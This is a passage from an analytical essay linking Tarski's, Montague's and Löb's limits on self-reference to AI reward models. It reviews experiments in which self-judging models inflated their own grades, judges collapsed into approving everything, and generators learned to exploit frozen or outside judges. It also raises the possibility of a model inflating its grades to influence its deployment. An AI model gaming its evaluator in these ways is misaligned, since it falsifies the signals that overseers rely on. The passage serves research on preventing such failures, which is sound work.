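He also accepts that exhaustive search can check one fixed finite structure, which is all that Melo and colleagues' example requires. Trakhtenbrot's theorem depends on the structures having no upper limit on their size. If a system and all its successors must fit into a fixed amount of memory, they have only finitely many possible states, so the verifier faces one enormous finite problem. The reply therefore works against a promise to verify every finite system, but not against a plan to verify one of limited size.

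A check that is possible in principle may still take too much computation to carry out. Gumbau Mezquita points out that chess is finite, with around 10⁴⁴ positions, and that working backwards from the final positions would settle the correct result of each, but no computer could get through them all. He argues that for sufficiently expressive specifications, checking even one finite structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. No fast general method is known for such problems.

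Testing a sample takes less work, but Gumbau Mezquita describes a changing system for which it always misleads. At stage t, the testers try inputs 0 to t, and the system handles these correctly and every later input wrongly. At the next stage the testers add an input, and the system changes to pass that one too. It therefore passes every test, even though it is unsafe at every stage. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't suggest that this is likely to happen by accident. It becomes more plausible if something selects systems for passing the tests, as training on a reward model does.

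### Hard to compute is not the same as undefinable

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, studied a kind of self-reference that is costly but not paradoxical. Suppose that a model has to follow three principles, each with two possible readings:

| Principle | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Be helpful | provide what users request | serve users' best interests |
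| Be honest | don't state falsehoods | actively correct misconceptions |
| Protect privacy | don't share data externally | don't record conversations |

Providing what users request requires a record of the conversation, so it conflicts with "don't record conversations". Correcting misconceptions may go against a user's request, so it requires the "best interests" reading of helpfulness. The statement to be judged is that its own terms have at least one consistent interpretation. It is true, because five of the eight combinations of readings satisfy both constraints.

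With n ambiguous terms there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about a trillion for 40 terms. Young proved that the general problem is NP-complete by showing that it includes 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that a list of conditions is satisfied. A program can quickly check a proposed interpretation, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

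Although the statement is about itself, it isn't a diagonal sentence, because its truth depends on the constraints and not on anyone's verdict. A program that runs long enough will always judge it correctly, even if the statement mentions that program by name. More computing power helps with Young's problem but doesn't help V0 judge its own diagonal sentence. Any other program that can run V0 can judge that sentence easily, whereas a large instance of Young's problem can be as hard for an outside judge as for the model itself.

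Young suggests, as a practical test, that a system cannot be completely verifying its interpretation of its principles if it answers complicated questions about them within seconds. This claim is too strong, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as the number of terms grows, and a computer can settle three terms, or thirty, very quickly. The test also assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, which nobody has proved. A weaker claim is reasonable. A model that grades answers against a long and ambiguous set of rules is almost certainly relying on shortcuts, and these may produce errors that a generator can learn to exploit, even if no output ever mentions the evaluator.

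## Whether acceptability is limited in the way truth is

Reward models usually score acceptability, of which truth is only one part. Tarski's argument relies on the T-schema, under which a sentence is true exactly when what it states is the case. Acceptability has no such schema in general. "Snow is white" is true but a poor answer to a question about rain, and a polite refusal can be acceptable without stating any fact. Whether acceptability has the same limit as truth therefore depends on what "acceptable" means.

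The differences show up with a single output:

The evaluator will reject this output.

Call this output the forecast. The evaluator has to approve or reject it, and its acceptability may depend on which. There are four possibilities:

| If the evaluator approves the forecast, it is | If the evaluator rejects the forecast, it is | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable | acceptable | approve |
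| unacceptable | unacceptable | reject |
| acceptable | unacceptable | either |
| unacceptable | acceptable | none |

An error is unavoidable only in the last row, where each verdict makes the opposite one correct. The published arguments are about truth, and this section extends them to acceptability using the same reasoning.

### True and useful

Suppose an output is acceptable if it is true and useful. As with D0, approving the forecast makes it false and therefore unacceptable, while rejecting it makes it true, and therefore acceptable if it is also useful. In most conversations it would be useless, so rejecting it would be correct. But it is easy to add something useful, as in "The pharmacy closes at six, and the evaluator will reject this output." If the pharmacy does close at six and the user wanted to know, both verdicts are wrong.

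Developers could deal with the forecast by stipulating that remarks about the evaluator are never useful, but this would not solve the problem for arithmetic. If a user asks whether a sentence of arithmetic is true, asserting that sentence is an acceptable reply exactly when it is true. An evaluator that judged all such replies correctly would also judge every sentence of arithmetic correctly, which no program can do. So this kind of acceptability is limited in the same way as truth, with the same exception for evaluators that read only short inputs.

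### In line with a written standard

Suppose an output is acceptable if it has at most 100 words and contains no home addresses. The forecast "The evaluator will reject this output" meets this standard whatever the evaluator does, so the only correct verdict is to approve it. Approving it makes the forecast false, but the standard permits false statements.

If the standard also requires every statement to be true, the evaluator can no longer judge the forecast correctly. A narrower rule, "Do not misstate what the evaluator will do", has the same effect. Other rules that mention the verdict do not cause this problem. Under the rule "Outputs must pass the evaluator", the forecast complies exactly when the evaluator approves it, so either verdict would be correct, though the rule gives the evaluator no reason to prefer one.

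Whether the limit on truth applies to rules about honesty depends on how honesty is defined. If an honest statement is one the generator believes, the forecast's honesty depends on what the generator believed when it wrote the forecast, and a later verdict can't change that. If honesty requires accuracy, the limit on truth applies.

A standard that mentions neither truth nor the evaluator may still be hard to apply. For example, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can check every program against a rule that code must never crash, and Young's ambiguous principles may take too long to interpret. But neither difficulty comes from the evaluator judging claims about itself.

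### What an informed person would approve

Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether it applies to something depends on how people would respond to that thing. The usual example is colour. Something is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers under normal conditions. As *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) explains, an account of this kind has to specify a response, who has it, and under what conditions. For acceptability, the response might be approval by doctors who have read the patient's notes and have an hour to think.

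Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, notes that the conditions can't just be whatever would guarantee the right response. If an "informed person" is defined as someone who never approves a bad answer, the definition doesn't help anyone find out which answers are bad.

Even with a good specification, it is unclear whether approval makes an output acceptable or only detects that it is. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks that the gods' love makes the acts pious, while Socrates thinks that the gods love them because they are pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a test for such cases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes. People's judgments under suitable conditions determine whether a thing has a quality only if four requirements hold:

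1. Anyone who has the concept can know, just by reflecting on it, that judgments made under those conditions match the facts.
2. The description of the conditions is substantial, and not just "whatever it takes to be right".
3. The conditions don't presuppose any facts about which things have the quality.
4. Nothing else explains why the first three requirements hold. People's judgments about their own pain meet those three, for example, but Wright attributes this to direct awareness of pain, not to any power of the judgments to create it.

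Wright argues that colour passes this test but shape does not. Measuring a surface with a ruler can correct a visual judgement about whether it is square, and we know only from experience that careful looking and careful measuring usually agree.

Wright's test, though not designed for reward models, suggests that acceptability is partly like colour and partly like shape. Tact is arguably like colour, because if careful readers who know the context find an answer tactful, it is hard to see what could overrule them. Whether 91 is prime is more like shape, because 7 × 13 = 91 whatever readers think. Where acceptability depends on such facts, informed readers' approval is at best good evidence that an answer is acceptable.

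On either view, a reviewer's approval is a fact outside the evaluator, and the evaluator can be wrong about it. Whether it must be wrong about the forecast depends on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who has no information about the verdict will respond the same way whichever it is, so the evaluator is right if its verdict matches that response. A reviewer who knows the verdict and approves only true statements will disapprove of the forecast if the evaluator approved it and approve of it if the evaluator rejected it, so the evaluator is wrong either way. Developers can avoid this by defining acceptability as the approval of someone who doesn't know the verdict and can't work it out, but that person is then less than fully informed about any output that mentions the verdict.

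Consulting the reviewer can also change the fact under review. Philosophers call this the chameleon problem. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer has to turn on the light to judge its colour, and the chameleon then turns green. If "red" means "would look red in good light", the chameleon was not red even in the dark. The output "No person has reviewed this answer" has the same problem, because it is true only until someone reviews it.

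Wright solves this by applying the definition only where the conditions already hold. If the light is good, the chameleon is green if and only if the observer judges it to be green. The definition then leaves the chameleon's colour in the dark undecided instead of giving the wrong answer. The same solution would be awkward for a reward model, because developers train reward models to estimate what people would say about outputs that nobody has reviewed.

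Pettit describes two theories of what makes a concept response-dependent. In one, redness is simply the disposition to look red. A drawback is that a tomato's redness then can't cause it to look red. In the other, "red" may refer to a physical property of surfaces, and people's responses explain only how the word came to refer to that property. Speakers who want to pick out the same property learn to discount the appearances that lead them to disagree. If acceptability works the second way, reviewers can discover that some of their own approvals don't count, such as those they gave to a wrong answer because it sounded confident.

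Well-informed reviewers may also disagree. Alfano's *A Danger of Definition; Polar Predicates in Metaethics* considers definitions of "pious" and "impious" in terms of what all the gods love or fail to love. If the gods disagree about everything, nothing is pious and nothing is impious. If there are no gods, everything is both or nothing is either, depending on how the definitions are worded. Similarly, if an output is acceptable when all informed reviewers approve it and unacceptable when none do, an output that divides them is neither. A reward model will still give it a score, even though there is no fact about its acceptability for that score to match.

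### Whatever the evaluator approves

The last possibility is that "acceptable" just means "approved by the evaluator". Either verdict on the forecast would then be correct, as would any other verdict the evaluator gave. This doesn't conflict with Tarski's theorem, because the set of outputs that a program approves is computable and therefore definable in arithmetic.

Under this definition, the limit disappears because the evaluator cannot be wrong. Even an evaluator that flipped a coin for each output would count as perfect. The definition also gives the evaluator more authority than Wright gives an observer of colours, who can still be wrong in bad light or when not paying attention.

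Some properties do hold because someone judges that they do. *Siding with euthyphro* (Ásta, 2010) argues that showing a concept to be response-dependent can support the view that the property itself is conferred. "Approved for release" is a plausible example, if a company's rules let the evaluator decide what the company releases. But developers also want to know whether the evaluator approves the right outputs, and if "right" means "approved by the evaluator", the answer is yes by definition. Anyone who measures a generator's progress only by its reward model's scores is in effect using this definition.

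Defining acceptability by the verdicts of a frozen judge makes mistakes possible again, but only for other evaluators. If "acceptable" means "approved by the version saved on 1 March", the April version can be wrong about what is acceptable, but the March version can't be, however bad its judgment was.

### Approving only what is true

Developers might settle for an evaluator that approves only true statements, even if it misses some. Such an evaluator is sound but incomplete, like a proof checker with true axioms. This suits training, which amplifies only the errors that give an output too high a score. A sound evaluator also avoids the forced error by withholding approval from the forecast. This makes the forecast true, so the evaluator misses a truth but does not approve a falsehood.

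Soundness by itself is easy to achieve, since an evaluator that rejects everything is sound. It is harder for an evaluator to be sound and also to approve the claim that it is sound. Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, discovered the underlying paradox while studying a puzzle about a teacher who announces a surprise exam. Later writers isolated the self-referential part of the announcement, which gives the knower paradox. Let g be the sentence "The reasoner does not know this sentence", where the reasoner is some ideally rational person. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, derives a contradiction from three assumptions:

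- Whatever the reasoner knows is true.
- The reasoner knows that if they know g, then g is true.
- If the reasoner knows a sentence, they also know whatever follows from it by logic and arithmetic.

The derivation is short.

1. Suppose the reasoner knows g. By the first assumption, g is true. But g states that the reasoner doesn't know it, which contradicts the supposition. So the reasoner doesn't know g.
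2. That is exactly what g states, so g is true.
3. This proof of g used only logic, arithmetic and the claim that if the reasoner knows g, then g is true. The reasoner knows that claim, by the second assumption, and therefore also knows g, by the third.
4. Step 3 contradicts step 1.

In 1963 Richard Montague proved a general version for any predicate K of sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a theory that extends arithmetic is inconsistent if it contains the following for all sentences φ and ψ:

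- K⌜φ⌝ → φ
- K⌜K⌜φ⌝ → φ⌝
- K⌜φ⌝, whenever φ is a theorem of arithmetic
- K⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (K⌜φ⌝ → K⌜ψ⌝)

A predicate that satisfies the T-schema also satisfies these four principles, so Montague's theorem extends Tarski's to predicates weaker than truth. Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, gives a more compact version that derives the contradiction from only a weak theory of arithmetic, the first principle, and a rule for inferring K⌜φ⌝ from φ.

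None of these works applies the result to reward models, but K can stand for "the evaluator approves". Let g now be "The evaluator does not approve this sentence". A sound evaluator doesn't approve g, so g is true. The statement "If the evaluator approves g, then g is true" is also true, and it asserts that the evaluator is reliable on just one sentence. But it is equivalent to g, because it amounts to "If the evaluator approves g, then the evaluator does not approve g", which is true exactly when the evaluator does not approve g. A sound evaluator that treats provably equivalent sentences alike therefore can't approve this true statement about its own soundness.

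According to Jerzak, nobody seriously considers giving up the principle that whatever is known is true, and philosophers have mostly argued about which of the other two assumptions to reject. He keeps all three and instead weakens classical logic, using a construction based on Kripke's. This approach is less promising for an evaluator, because its recorded verdicts don't allow a truth-value gap.

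Another response treats "knows that" as an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence as "not" does, instead of as a predicate, which applies to the sentence's name. Standard logics of this kind can't form g. Jerzak points out that they also can't express "John didn't know the first thing he said yesterday", and outputs such as "The evaluator rejected the first answer it scored yesterday" raise the same problem. Grim (1993) argues that the usual view of operators as a way out of the knower paradox is seriously incomplete. Laan's *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* (2025) defends using predicates despite Montague's paradox.

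### Löb's theorem

Proof systems have a similar limit. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether arithmetic can prove a sentence that states its own provability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can, by proving a more general theorem. Let T be a consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic, and write □A for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

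The proof in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T proves □A. T also proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □A → □□A. Suppose that T proves □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → A). In effect, S is "If T proves this sentence, then A".
2. T proves that S implies □S → A. By the first two facts, T also proves □S → (□□S → □A).
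3. By the third fact, T proves □S → □□S, and therefore □S → □A.
4. Adding the assumption that T proves □A → A gives □S → A.
5. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S. By the first fact, T then proves □S.
6. From □S and □S → A, T proves A.

This is the argument from Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". It yields a theorem instead of a paradox because T doesn't prove □A → A for every A.

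If T is sound, □A → A is true for every A, since everything T proves is true. But T can prove □A → A only when it already proves A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the trivial case. For example, a sound T never proves "0 = 1", so the conditional "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is true. T cannot prove this conditional, because it would then also prove "0 = 1". The conditional amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

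Set theory, which is stronger than the usual axioms of arithmetic, proves that all the theorems of those axioms are true, but it can't prove this about its own theorems. Without some guarantee of this kind, an outsider isn't justified in calling a system's unprovable sentence true. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, stresses that Gödel's sentence is true only if the system is consistent, and that no algorithm can determine for every system whether it is consistent. If an evaluator always returns a score, however, outsiders can check how it scores g.

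### Which assumptions a learned evaluator meets

A reward model that reads English meets the assumption about language, since English can express g. It doesn't meet the assumption of soundness, because reward models approve some falsehoods. Löb's theorem also requires a formal theory, which a reward model needn't contain.

Even an ideal evaluator can fail to satisfy some of the assumptions about consequences. Suppose an evaluator's scores obey the laws of probability and it approves any sentence that scores at least 0.5. It might score A at 0.6, "if A then B" at 0.6, and B at 0.2. It then approves both premises and rejects the conclusion. This violates Montague's fourth principle, and Löb's proof relies on the corresponding fact about provability.

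Jerzak's third assumption is weaker, because it concerns only what follows from a single known sentence. The ideal evaluator satisfies a version of it, since a consequence of one sentence is always at least as probable as that sentence. The argument about g therefore still applies. If this evaluator approved "If the evaluator approves g, then g is true", it would have to give g the same score as that sentence, and so would approve a falsehood. Probabilistic reflection loosens the requirements on how such an evaluator scores claims about its own scores, but it doesn't remove this error.

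Actual reward models may not satisfy even the weaker assumption. They may score two wordings of the same claim differently, and some consequences of a short sentence are too long to fit in their input. A reward model can also approve A without approving "The evaluator approves A", because it scores the two sentences separately. So neither Löb's theorem nor Montague's prevents a reward model from giving 0.99 to "Everything this evaluator approves is true". But this score is not evidence of soundness, because an evaluator that approved everything would approve that sentence too. As the textbook points out, an inconsistent theory likewise proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency.

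Both theorems concern approval that is supposed to guarantee truth, so neither applies directly to a standard that ignores truth, such as a word limit. A proof system can prove that a simple word-counting program approves only outputs of at most 100 words, even when the outputs include "This program will reject this output", because the claim concerns only their length.

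## What happens when a model is trained on its own verdicts

The theorems of Tarski, Montague and Löb give little reason to distrust a reward model that is never given a sentence about its own scores. Yet when developers train a model on grades it gives itself, the grades sometimes rise while the answers get worse. The judge and the generator share weights, early training and language, and any of these could be the cause. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 help to separate these possible causes, mostly by comparing a shared judge, which changes whenever the generator does, with a frozen one.

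In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and grade them, then trained it to prefer the answers it had graded higher. After three rounds, the model was better at both following instructions and grading. The researchers argued that a separate, frozen reward model holds training back because it can't improve along with the model it grades.

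### When a model's grade is its reward

In the most direct arrangement, a model does a task, grades its own work from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. "Wireheading" means tampering with the measure of success instead of succeeding. The word comes from experiments on rats that could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. There were three conditions:

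- In Control, the reward was an external score for the answer, and the model gave no grade.
- In Honest, the model graded itself, but the reward was still the external score.
- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward.

We can predict what should happen in Selfgrade with a short proof. Suppose that a model can always give itself a 1 and that honest grading earns at most 0.8 on average. Giving itself a 1 then earns at least 0.2 more per round on average and doesn't reduce later rewards, so the best strategy is to do it in every round.

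The models came close to this strategy within 500 rounds. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while the external score of its summaries was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in Control. The average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on summaries, but by only about 0.20 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Mistral inflated its grades on single-digit sums but still got about 75 per cent of them right.

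In Honest, the grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high. Part of that gap may be a difference in scale, because the external score measured word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary seldom uses most of the same words. But the comparison between Honest and Selfgrade doesn't depend on the scale. In both conditions the model graded its own work with the same prompt, so the extra inflation in Selfgrade came from making the grade the reward. Selfgrade in effect defines "acceptable" as "whatever the evaluator approves", and that reward contains no information about the answer.

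On the website of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades. Such a model could do so to influence whether developers deploy it. Their experiment did not test this.

In Selfgrade, the grade is part of the output, so training directly makes high grades more probable, as it would any other rewarded text. Many self-rewarding methods instead use the grades only to decide which answers to reinforce. When the same model writes and grades the answers, reinforcing those answers also changes how it grades, but the size of that effect is not obvious in advance.

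### How a shared judge spreads an error

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this side effect in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They applied Yuan's method to Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that test whether a model answers safely. The model judged each of its answers safe or unsafe, and OpenAI's GPT-5 served as the "oracle", a stand-in for the correct verdict. Before training, the oracle approved 89.9 per cent of the answers, and the model's verdict matched the oracle's on 84.8 per cent.

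Without interference, three rounds of training raised quality to 92.2 per cent and agreement to 91.1 per cent. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the training but flipped some of the model's correct verdicts in the first round. After the first update, they split each run into two branches. In one, the current model kept judging its own answers, and in the other, a copy of the original model judged them. Both branches started from the same damaged model and received no more flipped verdicts, so later differences between them should come from the judge.

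The table gives the change in answer quality in percentage points. The figures for the first update are the total change over three updates minus the later change.

| Agreement after flipping | First update, both branches | Next two updates, shared judge | Next two updates, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
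| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1 per cent agreement, the bad labels did almost no direct damage. The first update lowered quality by half a point, and with a frozen judge it fell little further. With a shared judge, it fell by another 12.8 points, although the model produced every new label without interference. The first update had evidently harmed the model's judging far more than its answers. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the later loss with a shared judge was smaller at 67.8 per cent agreement, at 9.2 points. But with a frozen judge the loss at that level was only 0.4 points, and the difference between the two judges is large at every level from 76.3 per cent down.

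Zhu and colleagues explain the spread with a calculation about a single update. Let g be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers, and h the gradient of a loss that measures errors in judging. An update moves the shared weights by −ηg, where η is a small step size, and so changes the judging loss by about

−η⟨g, h⟩.

If g and h point in broadly similar directions, the inner product ⟨g, h⟩ is positive, and training that improves the answers also improves the judging. If bad labels turn g far enough away from h, the inner product becomes negative and the same update makes the judging worse, so the next round's labels are less reliable. The proof covers one step, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that the errors must build up over many rounds.

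A remedy based on this calculation gives further evidence that changes to the judge cause the damage. The remedy uses 16 fixed question–answer pairs to find the directions of weight change that would alter the judge's verdicts on them, then removes half of each update along those directions. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, started with an agreement of only 71.8 per cent and collapsed without any tampering, its answer quality falling from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent in three rounds. With the remedy, answer quality fell only to 84.4 per cent. Changing only the training prompts, without flipping any labels, could also cause a collapse, and for Llama-3.1-8B a frozen judge confined most of the damage to the first round.

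Freezing the judge lowers quality when the labels are good. In the run without interference, Llama-3.1-8B reached 92.2 per cent with a shared judge and about 91.5 per cent with a frozen one, whose agreement with the oracle stayed at 84.8 per cent. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it fits Yuan's argument that a shared judge can improve. Sharing weights seems to amplify whatever the labels contain, good or bad, and the level of agreement at which improvement turns into decline differs from model to model.

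High agreement can be misleading, however. At the start the oracle approved 89.9 per cent of answers, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with it 89.9 per cent of the time, more often than the real judge did. Part of the rise to 91.1 per cent may therefore have come only from the judge becoming more lenient. When Llama-3.2-3B collapsed, its answer quality ended at 45.4 per cent and its agreement at 44.4 per cent. A judge that approved nearly every answer would produce roughly these figures, though other patterns of error could too.

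Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call this failure "always-yes collapse". They trained Cohere's Command R7B model to follow instructions with several parts, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The evaluator checked each requirement separately, so an answer that met two of the three earned 2/3. They then measured real success on IFEval, where a program with fixed rules checks whether the model followed the instructions, so this result doesn't depend on another language model's opinion.

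When the model and its judge shared weights, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues point out that a shared model can raise its measured reward by writing better answers or by becoming a more permissive judge, and the reward rises either way. With the original model kept fixed as the judge, the score was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8 per cent. It rose only when larger models from OpenAI were the judges, reaching 82.4 per cent with GPT-OSS-20B and 84.0 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B, also after 200 steps.

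### Fooling a frozen judge

An experiment with images suggests that freezing the judge solves less of the problem than Zhu's results might imply. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied Scale-RAE, a system that can both make images and answer questions about them. A semantic reward measured how strongly the system answered "yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. A second reward measured how well the system could remove noise added to a finished image, which tests confidence rather than meaning. They tried each reward with a shared judge and with a frozen one, five times each.

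With the semantic reward and a frozen judge, the judge's scores rose while the system's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points. With a shared judge, the GenEval score fell by 9.4 points, so about four fifths of the drop occurred even when the judge could not change. With the noise-removal reward, the GenEval score changed by at most 0.3 points under either judge, so training on a self-supplied reward does not always cause this failure.

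The images stayed varied and typical of the system's normal output, but their content drifted from the prompts. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Training had produced believable images that the judge scored too highly.

Chen and Pan also tested whether the shared judge itself got worse. Before training, they assembled pairs of images, each with one that suited the prompt and one that did not, and had the judge score the same pairs throughout training. The probability that the shared judge ranked the better image higher fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is chance, while the frozen judge stayed at 0.812. The training algorithm blocked any direct effect of the reward on the judge's weights, so this decline was a side effect of training the generator. In all five runs with a shared judge, the gap between the system's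 own scores and those of outside judges was wider than in any of the five runs with a frozen judge. If sharing made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252.

Chen and Pan's frozen judge did much worse than Zhu's, which lost only a tenth of a point after the first update at 72.1 per cent agreement. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning over thousands of steps gives a generator many more chances to find outputs that the judge overrates than the three rounds of preference training that Zhu and colleagues ran. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar divergence in text. Between steps 320 and 460, one generator's rating from the reward model used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from a reference evaluator fell from 803 to 502. The paper does not identify the cause or conclude that people would find the outputs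 worse.

A frozen judge can also become less reliable as the generator changes. Chen and Pan compared the frozen judge's rankings during training with those of an outside panel of three image-scoring models. The correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point and produced images on which the judge was much less reliable.

Chen and Pan updated the judge on the new images over five rounds of 2,000 steps, using labels that the judge itself supplied, and froze it again after each update. The correlation recovered briefly each time and then fell, and its peak dropped from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last. Training on its own labels taught the judge to repeat its verdicts on the new images but gave it no evidence about which verdicts were wrong.

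*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends updating the evaluator along with the generator, because a frozen evaluator's judgments become outdated. It also warns that without outside information, the two can settle on the same shortcuts.

### When sharing weights makes little difference

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics problems. An evaluator read each problem and solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?". The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Self-judging worked well for some time. With the current model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent, nearly matching training on the true answers. A frozen copy of the model worked about equally well as the evaluator, so sharing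 weights made little difference at this stage.

Rentschler and Roberts then continued the self-judged training well past the point where accuracy stopped rising. The reward kept increasing, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The evaluator tended to agree with confident statements, and the generator had learned to produce them.

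Adding outside judges did not prevent this. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the model's own verdict with those of three frozen models from other developers (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the generator learned to produce kinds of wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted. Models with different weights can have the same weaknesses, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text. Averaging mainly reduces errors that differ from judge to judge, so it does little about errors they all make.

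Conversely, a model can wrongly approve an answer that it knows how to check. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a judge based on Qwen3-4B that solved 93 per cent of a set of problems on its own. When asked to verify answers that training had made more convincing, it accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. The judge had the same weights and could see the wrong answer in both cases.

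A change of instructions removed nearly all the errors, so this result is hard to explain as a limit on what the judge could represent. The result also suggests a better reward. In a further test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and the reward depended on whether the two answers matched. Scores did not inflate over two rounds of training, but the generator's accuracy did not improve either. The method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem, so it can't catch a mistake that the network makes as both generator and judge.

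### Adding a few outside labels

External anchors, such as true answers or scores from an outside judge, helped in every experiment that used them. Rentschler and Roberts repeated the long training run but gave the evaluator the true answer for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had true answers for 10 per cent of the problems, and fell slightly but did not collapse when it had them for only 1 per cent.

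The reward's logarithmic form may explain why one per cent was enough. Raising the evaluator's probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward. An evaluator given the true answer might assign a wrong solution a probability of 0.001, which lowers the reward by about 6.8 compared with 0.90. One anchored prompt could therefore outweigh dozens of small gains from sounding confident. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation, and the same few labels might have less effect if the reward were limited to the range from 0 to 1.

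Chen and Pan combined anchors with a partly frozen judge. Their judge shared the generator's weights for the first 250 steps, so that it could follow the early changes, and then stayed fixed. After that, the outside panel's scores replaced the judge's on a small fraction of the images. The table compares versions of this method with alternatives on two image generators, Scale-RAE and Show-o2.

| Source of the reward | Share of images scored from outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 |
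|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 0.495 | 0.730 |
| Fixed judge alone | none | 0.449 | 0.694 |
| Fixed judge and panel | 1/16 | 0.544 | 0.755 |
| The same, with noisy copies scored too | 1/16 | 0.585 | 0.780 |
| The same, with images chosen for checking | 1/32 | 0.575 | 0.774 |
| The same, with images chosen for checking | 1/16 | 0.602 | 0.792 |
| Panel alone | all | 0.515 | 0.743 |
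| Separate judge of prompt matching | all | 0.560 | 0.768 |

Holding the judge fixed removed 89 per cent of the effect of shared weights on the outside scores, but quality still fell below its starting point. Adding panel scores for one image in sixteen turned the loss into a gain. The further rise from 0.544 to 0.602 came more from how Chen and Pan used the internal judge. They had it score several noisy copies of each image, which makes an image less likely to score high by accident. They also used the shared weights as a warning sign. If the current version of the network rated an image much higher than the fixed version did, they were more likely to send that image to the panel, and they also used the result to adjust the scores of images the panel had not seen.

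Training gave a lower GenEval result when the panel scored every image (0.515) than when it scored one in sixteen (0.544), yet the panel's own scores rose much more, by 1.39 units against 0.12. The generator had evidently learned to exploit the panel too, even though the two shared no weights. An outside judge's scores therefore stop being good evidence of quality once they become the main target of training. Chen and Pan also tried the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, but the outside scores still fell when the penalty was weak enough to allow learning, and stronger penalties prevented learning.

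Dash and colleagues added examples with known labels to the training of their shared judge, along with recent outputs that it had labelled with high confidence. They also added a penalty for outputting "yes" too readily on failed answers. After 100 steps the IFEval score was 77.0 per cent, up from the original 73.9 but well below the scores reached with the larger outside judges in 200 steps. The known labels seem to have kept the judge from collapsing without making it much more capable.

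Outside labels can also help developers notice a collapse. Zhu and colleagues estimated their judge's agreement with the oracle from only 32 labelled answers. The estimates averaged 90.5 per cent for a healthy run and 73.3 per cent for a failing one, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points, so developers could usually tell the two apart even with a sample this small. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey a wide range of training methods and similarly conclude that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

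### Whether any of these failures is Tarskian

The experiments suggest that failure comes from shared error, exploitation and drift, only some of which require the evaluator to be inside the system. Shared error comes from similar training, which is why three outside models accepted the same formulaic solutions. Exploitation requires only a flawed judge and a generator trained to find its flaws, so it affected Chen and Pan's outside panel too. Drift occurs when a shared judge's weights change along with the generator's, or when the generator's outputs change until a frozen judge can no longer assess them reliably.

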